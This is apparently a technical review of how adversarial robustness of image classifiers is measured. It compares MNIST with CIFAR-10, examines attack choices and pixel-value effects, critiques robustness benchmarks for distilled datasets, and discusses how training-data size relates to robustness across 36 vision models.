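LeNet scored 0.521 on MNIST and 0.097 on CIFAR-10. The gaps between the two datasets are far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which never exceeded 0.04 in the fully trained networks. Training first on one dataset and then on the other changed a final score by at most 0.024, so the last dataset a network was trained on mattered much more than the first.

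ResNet50 scored 3.5 times as high on the digit task as on the object task when tested on identical blended images. The researchers conclude that the task itself affects robustness, and this comparison supports that conclusion, at least under FGSM.

Their other conclusion, that the kind of image also matters, is less secure. They attribute the drop from plain to blended digits to the added complexity of a conflicting picture, but averaging also halves the digit's contrast. In an MNIST image, a white stroke differs from its black background by 1, while in the blended image the digit contributes a difference of only 0.5. A budget of 0.15 on blended images is therefore as large, relative to the digit's contrast, as 0.3 on plain ones.

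If accuracy on plain digits is almost zero by 0.3, halving the contrast would by itself halve R. The measured scores fell to 52% of their value on plain digits for ResNet50 and 48% for the fully connected network. Blending each digit with plain grey would halve the contrast without adding a conflicting object, which would show how much of the drop comes from the photograph.

### Chance levels, rebounds and coarse budgets

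R is a fair way to compare two datasets only if guessing is equally accurate on both. Suppose a model with two categories falls from 100% accuracy to 50% under the smallest attack and stays there, while a model with ten categories falls from 100% to 10%. Both then do no better than guessing, but R is about 0.5 for the first and about 0.1 for the second. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten equally likely categories, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons between them. For datasets with different numbers of categories, Kunhardt and colleagues suggest replacing accuracy with d′, a measure from signal detection theory that accounts for the number of possible answers.

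A strong attack can push accuracy below chance. The attacker deliberately steers the model to a wrong answer, so accuracy can fall to zero regardless of the number of categories. Accuracy that settles near chance usually means that the perturbation has damaged the image without steering the model toward any particular answer.

The accuracy of some CIFAR-10 models rose again at large budgets. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, but FGSM tries only one perturbed version of each image per budget, so at 0.3 it never tries the perturbation that succeeded at 0.05. A tester can correct this by counting an image as misclassified at every budget above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded. The rebound adds area under the CIFAR-10 curves, so the correction would widen MNIST's lead.

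The choice of budgets also distorts the scores. The smallest budget above zero was 0.0125, about 3.2/255. A model that loses all its accuracy before that point still gets the area of the triangle between the first two budgets, which gives it an R of 0.0125/(2 × 0.3) = 0.021. The fully connected network scored 0.023 on blended objects, barely above this minimum, so its score doesn't show how quickly it failed. Only three of the nine budgets lie at or below 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and they cover about a tenth of the interval. The rest of the score comes from larger perturbations than researchers normally allow on such photographs.

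The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 also depends on training length, even when models train for the same number of epochs on both. The fully connected network's score was three times as high on MNIST as on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, and nine times as high after 300.

### Whether FGSM was enough

The researchers say they used only FGSM because it had fooled the models in preliminary tests, it needed little enough computation to allow 20 runs, and they were not proposing a defence that might hide its weaknesses. They acknowledge that this goes against the guide by Carlini and colleagues, which warns against relying on FGSM.

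The argument about defences has some force, since many of the worst testing failures involved models built to resist attack. But FGSM can also miss weaknesses in ordinary networks, and by very different amounts on different datasets. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports these accuracies, in percent, for networks with standard training:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
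|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 93.1 | 55.2 | 2.6 |

FGSM overstated robust accuracy by at least 9 percentage points on the MNIST network and at least 52 on the CIFAR-10 network. An attack that is nearly sufficient for evaluating one model can therefore greatly overstate the robustness of another. The perturbation budgets differ, so these errors don't show on which dataset FGSM generally overstates robustness more.

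The 2021 scores may also be unreliable. Between epochs 100 and 125, ResNet50's mean R on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.076 to 0.139, and its standard deviation rose tenfold. The networks may have become overconfident, which weakens a cross-entropy attack, as happened with the edited training sets. Repeating the test with PGD and the ratio loss from AutoAttack would settle this.

MNIST models are probably still more robust than CIFAR-10 models. For the order to reverse, MNIST models would have to collapse at budgets of a few colour steps, as CIFAR-10 models do. The claim that MNIST models are four or nine times as robust is much weaker, since a stronger attack would lower both scores by unknown amounts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found the same order, with smaller losses on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it also used FGSM, so its results are open to the same doubt.

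### The same content with different pixel values

Digits and photographs differ in so many ways that a gap in robustness between them reveals little about its cause. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) started from one visible difference, which is that MNIST pixel values are nearly all black or white, whereas CIFAR-10 values spread over the whole range. The researchers made MNIST more like photographs in this respect and CIFAR-10 more like digits, while keeping the pictures recognisable and the labels unchanged.

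For MNIST, they blurred each digit by averaging over small squares and kept the brighter of the original and blurred value at every pixel, which surrounds the strokes with grey. They also made a version with only black and white. For CIFAR-10, they pushed every value x towards black or white with a saturation formula:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, and an infinite p gives pure black and white in each colour channel. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.83 at level 8.

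The researchers trained new networks on each version and evaluated them on test images altered the same way. They used adversarial training and PGD attacks at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

| Images | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
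| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, blurred over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, blurred over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original (saturation 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
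| CIFAR-10, black and white only | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

The clean accuracy of standard networks falls by 2 points from the original photographs to saturation 16, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rises by 36. The gain in robust accuracy depends on the network. It was 27 points from the original photographs to saturation 8 for a narrow network, and 35 for the one in the table, which is 16 times as wide.

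Gamma correction, a milder change, had similar effects. It brightens or darkens a picture by raising each pixel value to a fixed power. Across powers from 0.6 to 1.4, clean accuracy under standard training stayed almost the same, but robust accuracy varied widely. The same training method could therefore get different robustness scores on two sets of photographs of the same scenes taken at different exposures.

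### Why the pixel values matter

Ding and colleagues first explain why changing the images can affect robust accuracy differently from clean accuracy. A reversible change destroys no information, so the best achievable clean accuracy stays the same. But it can change the distances between images, and the attacker's budget limits how far each image can be moved.

Their example has d input values, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds one half, an attacker with budget ε can flip the answer only when that value lies within ε of one half. This is true of a fraction 2ε of the points, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255. They then rearrange the points so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds d/2. The best classifier still makes no errors on clean points, but at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of the points are vulnerable. With CIFAR-10's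 3,072 values and the same budget, that is at least about 92%. The vulnerability is so high because the sum has a standard deviation of 16, while an attacker who moves every value by ε in the same direction can shift it by about 96.

Black-and-white images are the opposite extreme. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a 0 only to 0.3 and lower a 1 only to 0.7. Rounding recovers the original image, so a network that rounds its input first has the same robust and clean accuracy at any budget below 0.5. The high scores on such images therefore need not come from a weak attack. Ding and colleagues also trained a network on black-and-white MNIST with a method that proves robustness. Its certified error was 3.0%, compared with 37.7% for the same method on the original digits.

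Saturation brings CIFAR-10 close to this situation. In the original photographs, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can push any of the 16 colour levels nearest to mid-grey to the other side of it. At saturation 4, this works only for the two nearest levels, and at saturation 8 for none. The attacker then cannot change the black-and-white version of each picture. A standard network can correctly classify 80.3% of the test images from that version alone, and robust accuracy levels off at almost the same figure.

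Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they tested two others. One was that attackers have less room to change saturated values, which lie at the edge of the permitted range and can move in only one direction. This makes the space of possible perturbations around a black-and-white CIFAR-10 image smaller than around an original one by a factor of about 2²⁹⁸⁸. If this caused the gain, letting the attack go outside the range from 0 to 1 should have removed it, but robust accuracy on the black-and-white images fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

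The other possible explanation was the distance between classes, which saturation increases. Distance and robust accuracy rose together across the versions of each dataset, with one exception. To test whether distance was the cause, the researchers reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until their average ℓ2 distance between classes matched that of the digits blurred over 3 × 3 pixels. Robust accuracy was 91.3% for the blurred digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones, so datasets with the same distance between classes can have quite different robust accuracies. The lower-contrast black-and-white digits still have a gap of 0.82 between dark and light, more than twice the budget, so rounding still undoes the attack.

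### What the same budget means for different images

A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε has an ℓ2 size of at most ε√d, which an attacker reaches by changing all d input values by ε. This maximum is about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 6.1 for ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels at 4/255, and 8.4 for MNIST at 0.3. ImageNet's usual ℓ∞ budget is half that of CIFAR-10, but it allows a perturbation with 3.5 times the ℓ2 size.

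This doesn't make the ImageNet test 3.5 times as hard, because distances between images also grow with size. Replacing each pixel in two images with a 2 × 2 block of copies quadruples the number of values and doubles both the ℓ2 distance between the images and ε√d. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, an attacker could cover only half as large a fraction of that distance.

Real images at higher resolution also contain more detail, which copying pixels doesn't add. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of resolution by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and training separate models at each size. The measure was the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust model at each size, this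 change fell by a factor of about 6 from the smallest size to the largest on a set of food photographs, and by a factor of more than 20 on a set where the task was to tell which program had generated a picture.

The larger food photographs look more vulnerable than the smaller ones if we measure the change per value, but less vulnerable if we measure the total ℓ2 size. At 64 pixels, the most robust model required a typical change of 4.5/255 per value, for a total ℓ2 size of 2.0. At 400 pixels, it required only 1.9/255 per value, but the total was 5.2. A table of robust accuracies at one ℓ2 budget could therefore rank the two image sizes in the opposite order from a table at one average change.

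### Distances between classes

The images in a dataset also limit the perturbation budget ε. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't be robust on both originals. The budget should therefore be less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

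Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four training sets. The last column gives the distance divided by twice the budget. A value below 1 would mean that perfect robust accuracy is impossible.

| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
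| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three faulty images, and the ImageNet figure leaves out duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists at the usual budget. Low robust accuracy on these datasets therefore comes from how networks learn, not from overlapping classes. At MNIST's other common budget, 0.3, the ratio is only 1.2. By this measure, MNIST at 0.3 is a harder test than CIFAR-10 at 8/255, yet adversarially trained models do far better on it.

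Risse and colleagues measured distances between classes for six datasets and concluded that perturbation budgets must suit the data. In samples of 10,000 images, the smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST, but on the traffic signs it would let an attacker turn some signs into others. They put the point at which accuracy and robustness must conflict on CIFAR-10 at about 0.25, close to the full distance between classes, but the conflict begins at half that distance, about 0.135.

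The smallest distance is a crude guide because it describes a single pair of images and shrinks as a dataset grows. Yang's figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are lower than those of Risse and colleagues, partly because Yang's come from full training sets. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) measures label sharpness, which is roughly how similar images with different labels can be. Networks trained on datasets with sharper labels were more vulnerable to FGSM, and medical image sets usually had sharper labels than sets of everyday photographs.

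Recent papers adjust perturbation budgets to the data. *SORA* (2026) lowers the budget from 8/255 to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale medical images, to avoid changing what the images show. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) trains neural networks at 8/255 for Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 for KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and 24/255 for QMNIST (an extended set of digits). These choices make sense within each dataset, but the resulting robust accuracies can't be compared directly across datasets.

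A tester could try to correct for this by setting each dataset's budget to the same fraction of its class separation. CIFAR-10's budget of 8/255 is about 15% of its class separation, 0.212, which corresponds to a budget of about 0.11 on MNIST. But Ding and colleagues' experiments with matched digits show that large differences remain even when separation is equal. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, also found that there is no standard way to measure separation on real datasets. It found that the effect of separation is hard to isolate, too, because changing other properties often changes separation. For example, reducing the number of values per image usually brings the classes closer together.

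### From a harder dataset to a better training set

Comparisons across test sets can answer questions about learning. If standard networks lose more accuracy on objects than on digits in identical pictures, the task affects robustness. If adversarial training reaches 43% on one version of CIFAR-10 and 79% on another, a researcher who tests a new defence on one version can't assume it will do as well on the other. Ding and colleagues add that a dataset that is harder to classify isn't necessarily a harder test of robustness. They compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that keeps only the outlines of the clothes. Standard training gave higher clean accuracy on the full pictures (92.7%, against 88.3% on the outlines), but adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy on the outlines (86.6%, against 65.3% on the full pictures).

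Choosing a training set for a particular job is different, because the job determines which images the model receives and when an attacker can change them. A digit model can't replace an object model, however robust it is. Less obviously, a similar problem applies to models trained on saturated photographs. The 79.4% at saturation 16 is for an attacker who changes the picture after saturation. If a system instead receives ordinary photographs and saturates them before classification, an attacker can change a value from 0.49 to 0.51, well within the 8/255 budget, and saturation will turn those values into 0.19 and 0.81. The network then receives a change about 20 times as large as the budget, and the published score doesn't measure its accuracy under such changes.

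The outlines of clothes raise the same issue. They would be the better training images if the attacker could alter only the finished outlines, but the result doesn't show which set is better if the attacker can alter the original photographs. To choose between the two sets, a tester would run both systems, including any preprocessing, on the same original photographs, attacked with the same perturbation budget, and count the correct answers. Differences in image size, contrast and class separation would then no longer distort the comparison.

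## Distilled training sets and composite robustness scores

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class, so that a network can train on them quickly and still recognise real photographs. Researchers publish and compare the distilled sets themselves. Two benchmarks from 2024 rank these sets by how well the networks trained on them resist attack. All the networks are tested on the same photographs, which avoids the problems of comparing digits with objects, but the way the benchmarks turn accuracies into scores causes other problems.

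### How distillation works

Liu and Du (2025), in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, give the original formulation as an optimisation on two levels:

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[L(D;\theta_T)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(S;\theta_{t-1})$$

D is the original training set, S the synthetic one and θ the network's weights. The right-hand formula describes training a network on S for T steps, starting from random weights. The left-hand one describes adjusting the images in S until the trained network has a low loss on D.

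Differentiating through a whole training run takes a lot of computation, so later methods match simpler quantities between real and synthetic data. DC adjusts the synthetic images until they produce nearly the same loss gradients as real ones, and DSA adds random flips, crops and similar changes to this procedure. MTT matches the path that the weights follow during training, and DM matches the features that networks extract from the images.

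Researchers state the size of a distilled set in images per class. Ten images per class on CIFAR-10 makes 100 images, or 0.2% of the original 50,000. The formula above does not involve an attack. The adv-KIP method adds an attack, but its apparent robustness disappeared under AutoAttack.

### DD-RobustBench

In *DD-RobustBench*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) tested nine distillation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 categories at 64 × 64 pixels), with 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 images per class. They also tested one method on ImageNet and another on six ten-category subsets of it. For most methods, they trained five copies of a small convolutional network on each distilled set for 1,000 epochs.

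They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), two other gradient attacks, VMIFGSM and Jitter, and AutoAttack. The perturbation budgets were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for the first five attacks and 1/255 to 4/255 for AutoAttack.

This design controls the network, the training schedule and the attack settings better than most of the comparisons above, though SRe2L and D4M keep their own training recipes. The researchers also chose each network's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the scores for every set.

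They conclude that distilled sets generally give more robust models than the original data, and that smaller distilled sets do better than larger ones. Their AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 show how much this depends on the budget. In the table, IDM is a refinement of DM, and the figures are percentages.

| Training set | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 photographs | 84.45 | 41.76 | 12.44 | 2.49 | 0.49 |
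| DC, 1 image per class | 29.73 | 23.48 | 18.19 | 13.93 | 10.25 |
| DC, 50 images per class | 55.08 | 30.03 | 13.38 | 5.05 | 1.49 |
| IDM, 10 images per class | 58.84 | 38.61 | 22.63 | 11.61 | 5.38 |

Only 3 of the 45 distilled sets beat the full training set at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but 43 do at 2/255, the budget used for the paper's main results. The advantage of small sets also depends on the budget, since DC with 50 images per class beats DC with one at 1/255 but loses to it at 2/255.

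The smallest sets lead at large perturbation budgets, but this means little because only two of the 45 sets score above the 10% a constant classifier would get at 4/255.

Wu and colleagues compare sets mainly by drop rate, the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes. Drop rate is one minus relative robustness, so it also favors inaccurate models. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, the DC set with one image per class has a drop rate of 39%, and the IDM set in the table has 62%. The DC set therefore ranks as more robust, although the network trained on the IDM set classifies more images correctly both with and without the attack.

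The ranking also depends on the network. The researchers distilled four sets with the small convolutional network, then trained a ResNet18 on them as well. The table gives PGD accuracy at 2/255 for CIFAR-10 with ten images per class.

| Distillation method | Small convolutional network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MTT | 21.95 | 5.37 |
| DSA | 20.01 | 8.02 |
| DC | 18.27 | 0.00 |
| DM | 14.74 | 10.68 |

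DM moves from last place to first. DC falls to zero, probably because the ResNet18 overfits such a small set, as Wu and colleagues suggest. Using a fixed network makes the comparison fair, but the result holds only for that network.

Their experiments varied one part of the distillation process at a time. With DSA, using only random flips gave 21.76% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with 19.11% for the full set of augmentations and 16.00% for none. Clean accuracy was highest with the full set. Another method, IDC, packs several shrunken pictures into each synthetic image. Storing a three-by-three grid of pictures instead of one full picture raised clean accuracy from 51.81% to 63.54% but lowered robust accuracy from 21.27% to 14.88%.

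On ImageNet, no network scored above 0.02% under AutoAttack at 2/255, whether it was trained on distilled images or the full training set, so this test can't be used to rank them.

### BEARD's combined index

*BEARD* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) replaces robust accuracy with scores that also count the time an attack takes. It tests six distillation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with 1, 10 and 50 images per class, again using one small convolutional network. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW, DeepFool and AutoAttack, in targeted and untargeted versions, with a budget of 8/255 for all except CW and DeepFool.

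The scores start from the attack success rate (ASR), the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The attack success time (AST) is the average time that a successful attack needs. From these come a robustness ratio (RR), an attack efficiency ratio (AE) and a combined index (CREI):

$$\mathrm{RR}=100\left[1-\frac{\text{mean ASR}}{\text{max ASR}}\right]\qquad \mathrm{AE}=100\,\frac{\text{mean AST}}{\text{max AST}}\qquad \mathrm{CREI}=\alpha\,\mathrm{RR}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AE}$$

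The means and maxima are taken over the models and attacks in the comparison. Higher values are supposed to indicate a more robust model. The published scores are consistent with α = 0.5.

The combined index can rank two datasets in the opposite order from robust accuracy. Suppose we test one model per dataset with one attack, the highest success rate in the pool is 80%, and the attack on each model takes a fifth of the longest time in the pool.

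| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR | RR | AE | CREI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 50% | 37.5 | 20 | 28.75 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20% | 75 | 20 | 47.5 |

Model A is more accurate than model B on both clean and attacked images, but B has a much higher index. The attack success rate is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so it is always low for a model that classifies few clean images correctly.

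DD-RobustBench found that PGD with a budget of 8/255 left every CIFAR-10 network trained on ten images per class with under 0.4% accuracy. When robust accuracy is close to zero, the success rate nearly equals clean accuracy, so the robustness ratio is higher for the sets that give the least accurate models. That may explain much of BEARD's finding that robustness falls as sets grow. For DC on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attacks, the index drops from 41.11 with one image per class to 22.50 with 50.

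The time term can also change the ranking. These are the top three entries on BEARD's leaderboard for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, combining the three set sizes:

| Method | RR | AE | CREI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 33.03 | 23.89 | 28.46 |
| DM | 34.50 | 22.13 | 28.32 |
| DSA | 36.53 | 18.97 | 27.75 |

The robustness ratio alone gives the reverse order. IDM ranks first because attacks on it take longer and because α is 0.5. DM would rank first at α = 0.58, and DSA would rank first at α = 0.65. Zhou and colleagues describe α as adjustable to the needs of the evaluation but give no reason for weighting time and success equally.

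Attack time is relevant when an attacker has to act quickly or pay for many attacks. But it depends on the hardware and the attack code as well as the model, and a slow attack still counts if it fools the model. Reporting time separately would let readers decide how much it matters.

The untargeted row in the paper's summary table repeats the targeted figures, so BEARD's leaderboard is a better source for the untargeted ratios. Adversarial training also changes the ranking. Under untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the full training set has the lowest index with standard training (25.12) and the highest with adversarial training (41.33).

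### C²R and the average over attacks

*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents C²R, a method meant to build robustness into the distilled images. During distillation, C²R attacks images with a fast variant of PGD, measures how far the correct category's score stays ahead of the highest wrong one, and works first on the images with the smallest lead. An extra loss term pulls together the features of clean and attacked images from the same category and pushes different categories apart.

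The C²R paper reports that its method beats earlier robust distillation methods by 2.8% on average, which appears to mean percentage points, judging by the gains in its tables. It lists the same six attacks as DD-RobustBench, but the main results behind the average cover five, all at ℓ∞ 2/255. The AutoAttack results, at 1/255 to 4/255, are in an appendix.

The next table compares C²R with two competing methods, D4M and ROME (which is also designed for robustness), on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. It also includes IDM, which the C²R paper leaves out. IDM's figures come from DD-RobustBench and should be about as comparable as D4M's, since both papers report the same D4M figures. The "five attacks" column is the mean accuracy under FGSM, PGD, CW, VMIFGSM and Jitter, and AA stands for AutoAttack.

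| Method | Clean | Five attacks, 2/255 | AA, 1/255 | AA, 2/255 | AA, 3/255 | AA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 48.31 | 28.41 | 30.56 | 18.95 | 6.38 | 2.31 |
| ROME | 47.94 | 24.81 | 28.89 | 16.10 | 5.84 | 2.03 |
| D4M | 48.16 | 20.47 | 32.19 | 18.51 | 10.23 | 5.07 |
| IDM | 58.84 | 23.88 | 38.61 | 22.63 | 11.61 | 5.38 |

C²R, ROME and D4M have nearly the same clean accuracy, so differences in their robust accuracy are easy to interpret. C²R leads D4M by about 8 points on the five-attack average. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, it leads by only 0.4 points, roughly one standard error of a single score, and D4M is ahead at the other three budgets. IDM's clean accuracy is more than ten points higher than C²R's. It trails C²R by 4.5 points on the five-attack average but beats it at every AutoAttack budget. C²R beats ROME throughout, so it seems to improve on the earlier robust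 method.

Average accuracy over several attacks measures robustness to an attacker who picks one at random. A real attacker can try them all, so an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as in AutoAttack. The resulting accuracy can be no higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. An average also depends on which attacks are included. Adding a weak attack raises it, and adding several similar attacks gives that type extra weight. In DD-RobustBench, CW and VMIFGSM at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the network trained on all of CIFAR-10 to 0%, while Jitter left it at 8%. The average of the three is above zero even though the model has no robustness left at that perturbation size.

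On CIFAR-10, C²R's accuracy is higher under PGD than under one-step FGSM, which is a common warning sign of a faulty attack. With one image per class it is 23.84% against 23.64%, and with ten it is 29.12% against 28.24%. As with adv-KIP, PGD is also not an independent test of C²R, because a form of it was used to make the images.

Clean accuracy differs much more at other set sizes. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, C²R has 35.04% and D4M 23.39%. With 50 per class on TinyImageNet, C²R has 27.53% and D4M 42.89%, and D4M also has higher accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 (10.49% to 4.53%). C²R is behind in ten of the 60 AutoAttack results, including this one. The appendix lists its gain as +0.00 in all ten, so averaging the listed gains would overstate its advantage.

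Li and colleagues say that results are sensitive to the threat model and the evaluation protocol, and they ask researchers to specify both clearly. However, their own main table has columns for 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 images per class, while their training settings mention only 1, 10 and 50. Every figure for ROME at 5 and 30 images lies on a straight line between its neighbours, to within rounding, and so do C²R's clean and PGD accuracies. For example, C²R's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 29.12% with 10 images, 27.04% with 50, and exactly halfway between, 28.08%, with 30. The columns for 5 and 30 images look interpolated, and until Li and colleagues explain them, they shouldn't count as separate evidence for the 2.8-point gain.

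## Thirty-six vision models and the size of their training data

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing vision models to see whether training on more images makes models harder to fool. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers used the models as published, except that they added a final classification layer to three of them.

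Their tests set no limit on the size of a perturbation and assume that the attacker knows nothing about the model's weights or gradients (the black-box setting). They changed the ImageNet test photographs in six ways:

| Kind of change | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Random colour changes | Hue, saturation, contrast or brightness shifted by a random amount |
| Circle masks | A pattern of circles laid over the picture at four opacities, from 20% to 55% |
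| Polygon masks | Five patterns of nested polygons, one of them at three opacities |
| New backgrounds | The object cut out of its photograph and placed on black or on a noise pattern |
| Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Paintings, sketches, embroidery and other versions of 200 categories |

The score is the attack success rate, which is the share of the images the model originally classified correctly that it gets wrong after the change. BEARD's attack success rate divides by all test images instead. The researchers averaged the score within each kind of change and then across the six kinds.

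### Data size and model size

Let A be the average attack success rate in percent, D the number of training images and M the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line for each size separately:

$$A=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D \qquad\qquad A=141.18-13.39\log_{10}M$$

A tenfold increase in images is associated with a success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with one about 13.4 points lower. The data line falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion.

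The data line doesn't show what more images would do for a given network, because models trained on more images also tend to be larger. The correlation between the two sizes is 0.59. To separate them, the researchers fitted both at once:

$$A=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}M$$

Among models of equal size, ten times the data is associated with a drop of only 0.46 points. Model size accounts for the other 2.7 points. Among these models, each tenfold increase in data comes with about 1.65 times as many parameters on average. The base-10 logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.22, and 12.53 × 0.22 is about 2.7.

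The paper gives no error bars. Ordinary least squares on its per-model figures reproduces the three equations almost exactly and gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the data effect in the joint fit. The results for these 36 models are therefore compatible with no data effect and, barely, with the full 3.2 points. The two sizes together explain only about 29% of the variation between models.

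Zimmerli and colleagues still find the data-only line useful, since in practice nobody trains a huge model on a small dataset. That is reasonable for guessing how a newly released model will perform, but the line is little help in choosing between two training sets for the same network.

### What else differs between published models

Correcting for model size does not account for many other differences between models. The paper lists both Swin-L-384 and ViT-MAE as trained on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, yet their average success rates are 22% and 66%. This 44-point gap is more than three times the drop that the data-only line predicts over its entire range. The two models differ in architecture and training objective. ViT-MAE also had only one new layer trained for classification, and its clean accuracy was just 52.3%.

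DINOv2-G and SigLIP2-SO400 each have about 1.14 billion parameters. SigLIP2-SO400 learned from 22 billion images, about 155 times as many as DINOv2-G, but 16% of attacks on it succeed, compared with 10% for DINOv2-G. The researchers attribute DINOv2's lower rate to the careful selection of its training images. This may be right, but SigLIP2 also learned from captions, which DINOv2 did not use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image selection.

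When the researchers fitted separate lines for web-crawled and other training sets, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of 4.4 points in each group, and the web-crawled line was almost 7 points higher. The estimated drop is therefore 0.5, 3.2 or 4.4 points, depending on what the fit holds constant. A regression can correct only for recorded properties, and Zimmerli and colleagues list the lack of standard dataset documentation as a limitation. The studies that added images to CIFAR-10 could avoid much of this problem by training the same network with and without the added images.

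Two BEiTv2 models in the paper come close to a comparison in which only the training data differs. They share a design and size, but one had its final training on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs alone, while the other first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million. The average success rate is 25.4% for the first and 20.1% for the second. About 2 of the 5.3 points come from a single test, which places objects on a noise background, where the rate falls from 61.1% to 23.9%. The second model also had an extra stage of training, so the additional images may not explain the whole difference.

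### Four CLIP models of the same size

The paper also examines four CLIP ViT-L/14 models in detail, each with about 428 million parameters. The table gives their clean accuracy on ImageNet and attack success rates in percent.

| Training set | Images | Clean accuracy | Circles, 20% opacity | Circles, 55% opacity | Corruptions | Renditions | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, small | 400M | 72.3 | 23.2 | 83.0 | 28.9 | 9.5 | 27.1 |
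| MetaCLIP, full | 2.5B | 74.2 | 18.8 | 77.3 | 24.9 | 8.3 | 24.3 |
| DFN-2B | 2B | 78.9 | 15.0 | 87.7 | 22.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| Merged-2B | 2B | 77.4 | 11.6 | 69.8 | 15.4 | 6.3 | 18.5 |

Both MetaCLIP datasets were selected by matching captions against a list of terms. The average is 2.8 points lower for the model trained on six times as many images. This is the best evidence here for an effect of dataset size, although the two models are listed with different activation functions.

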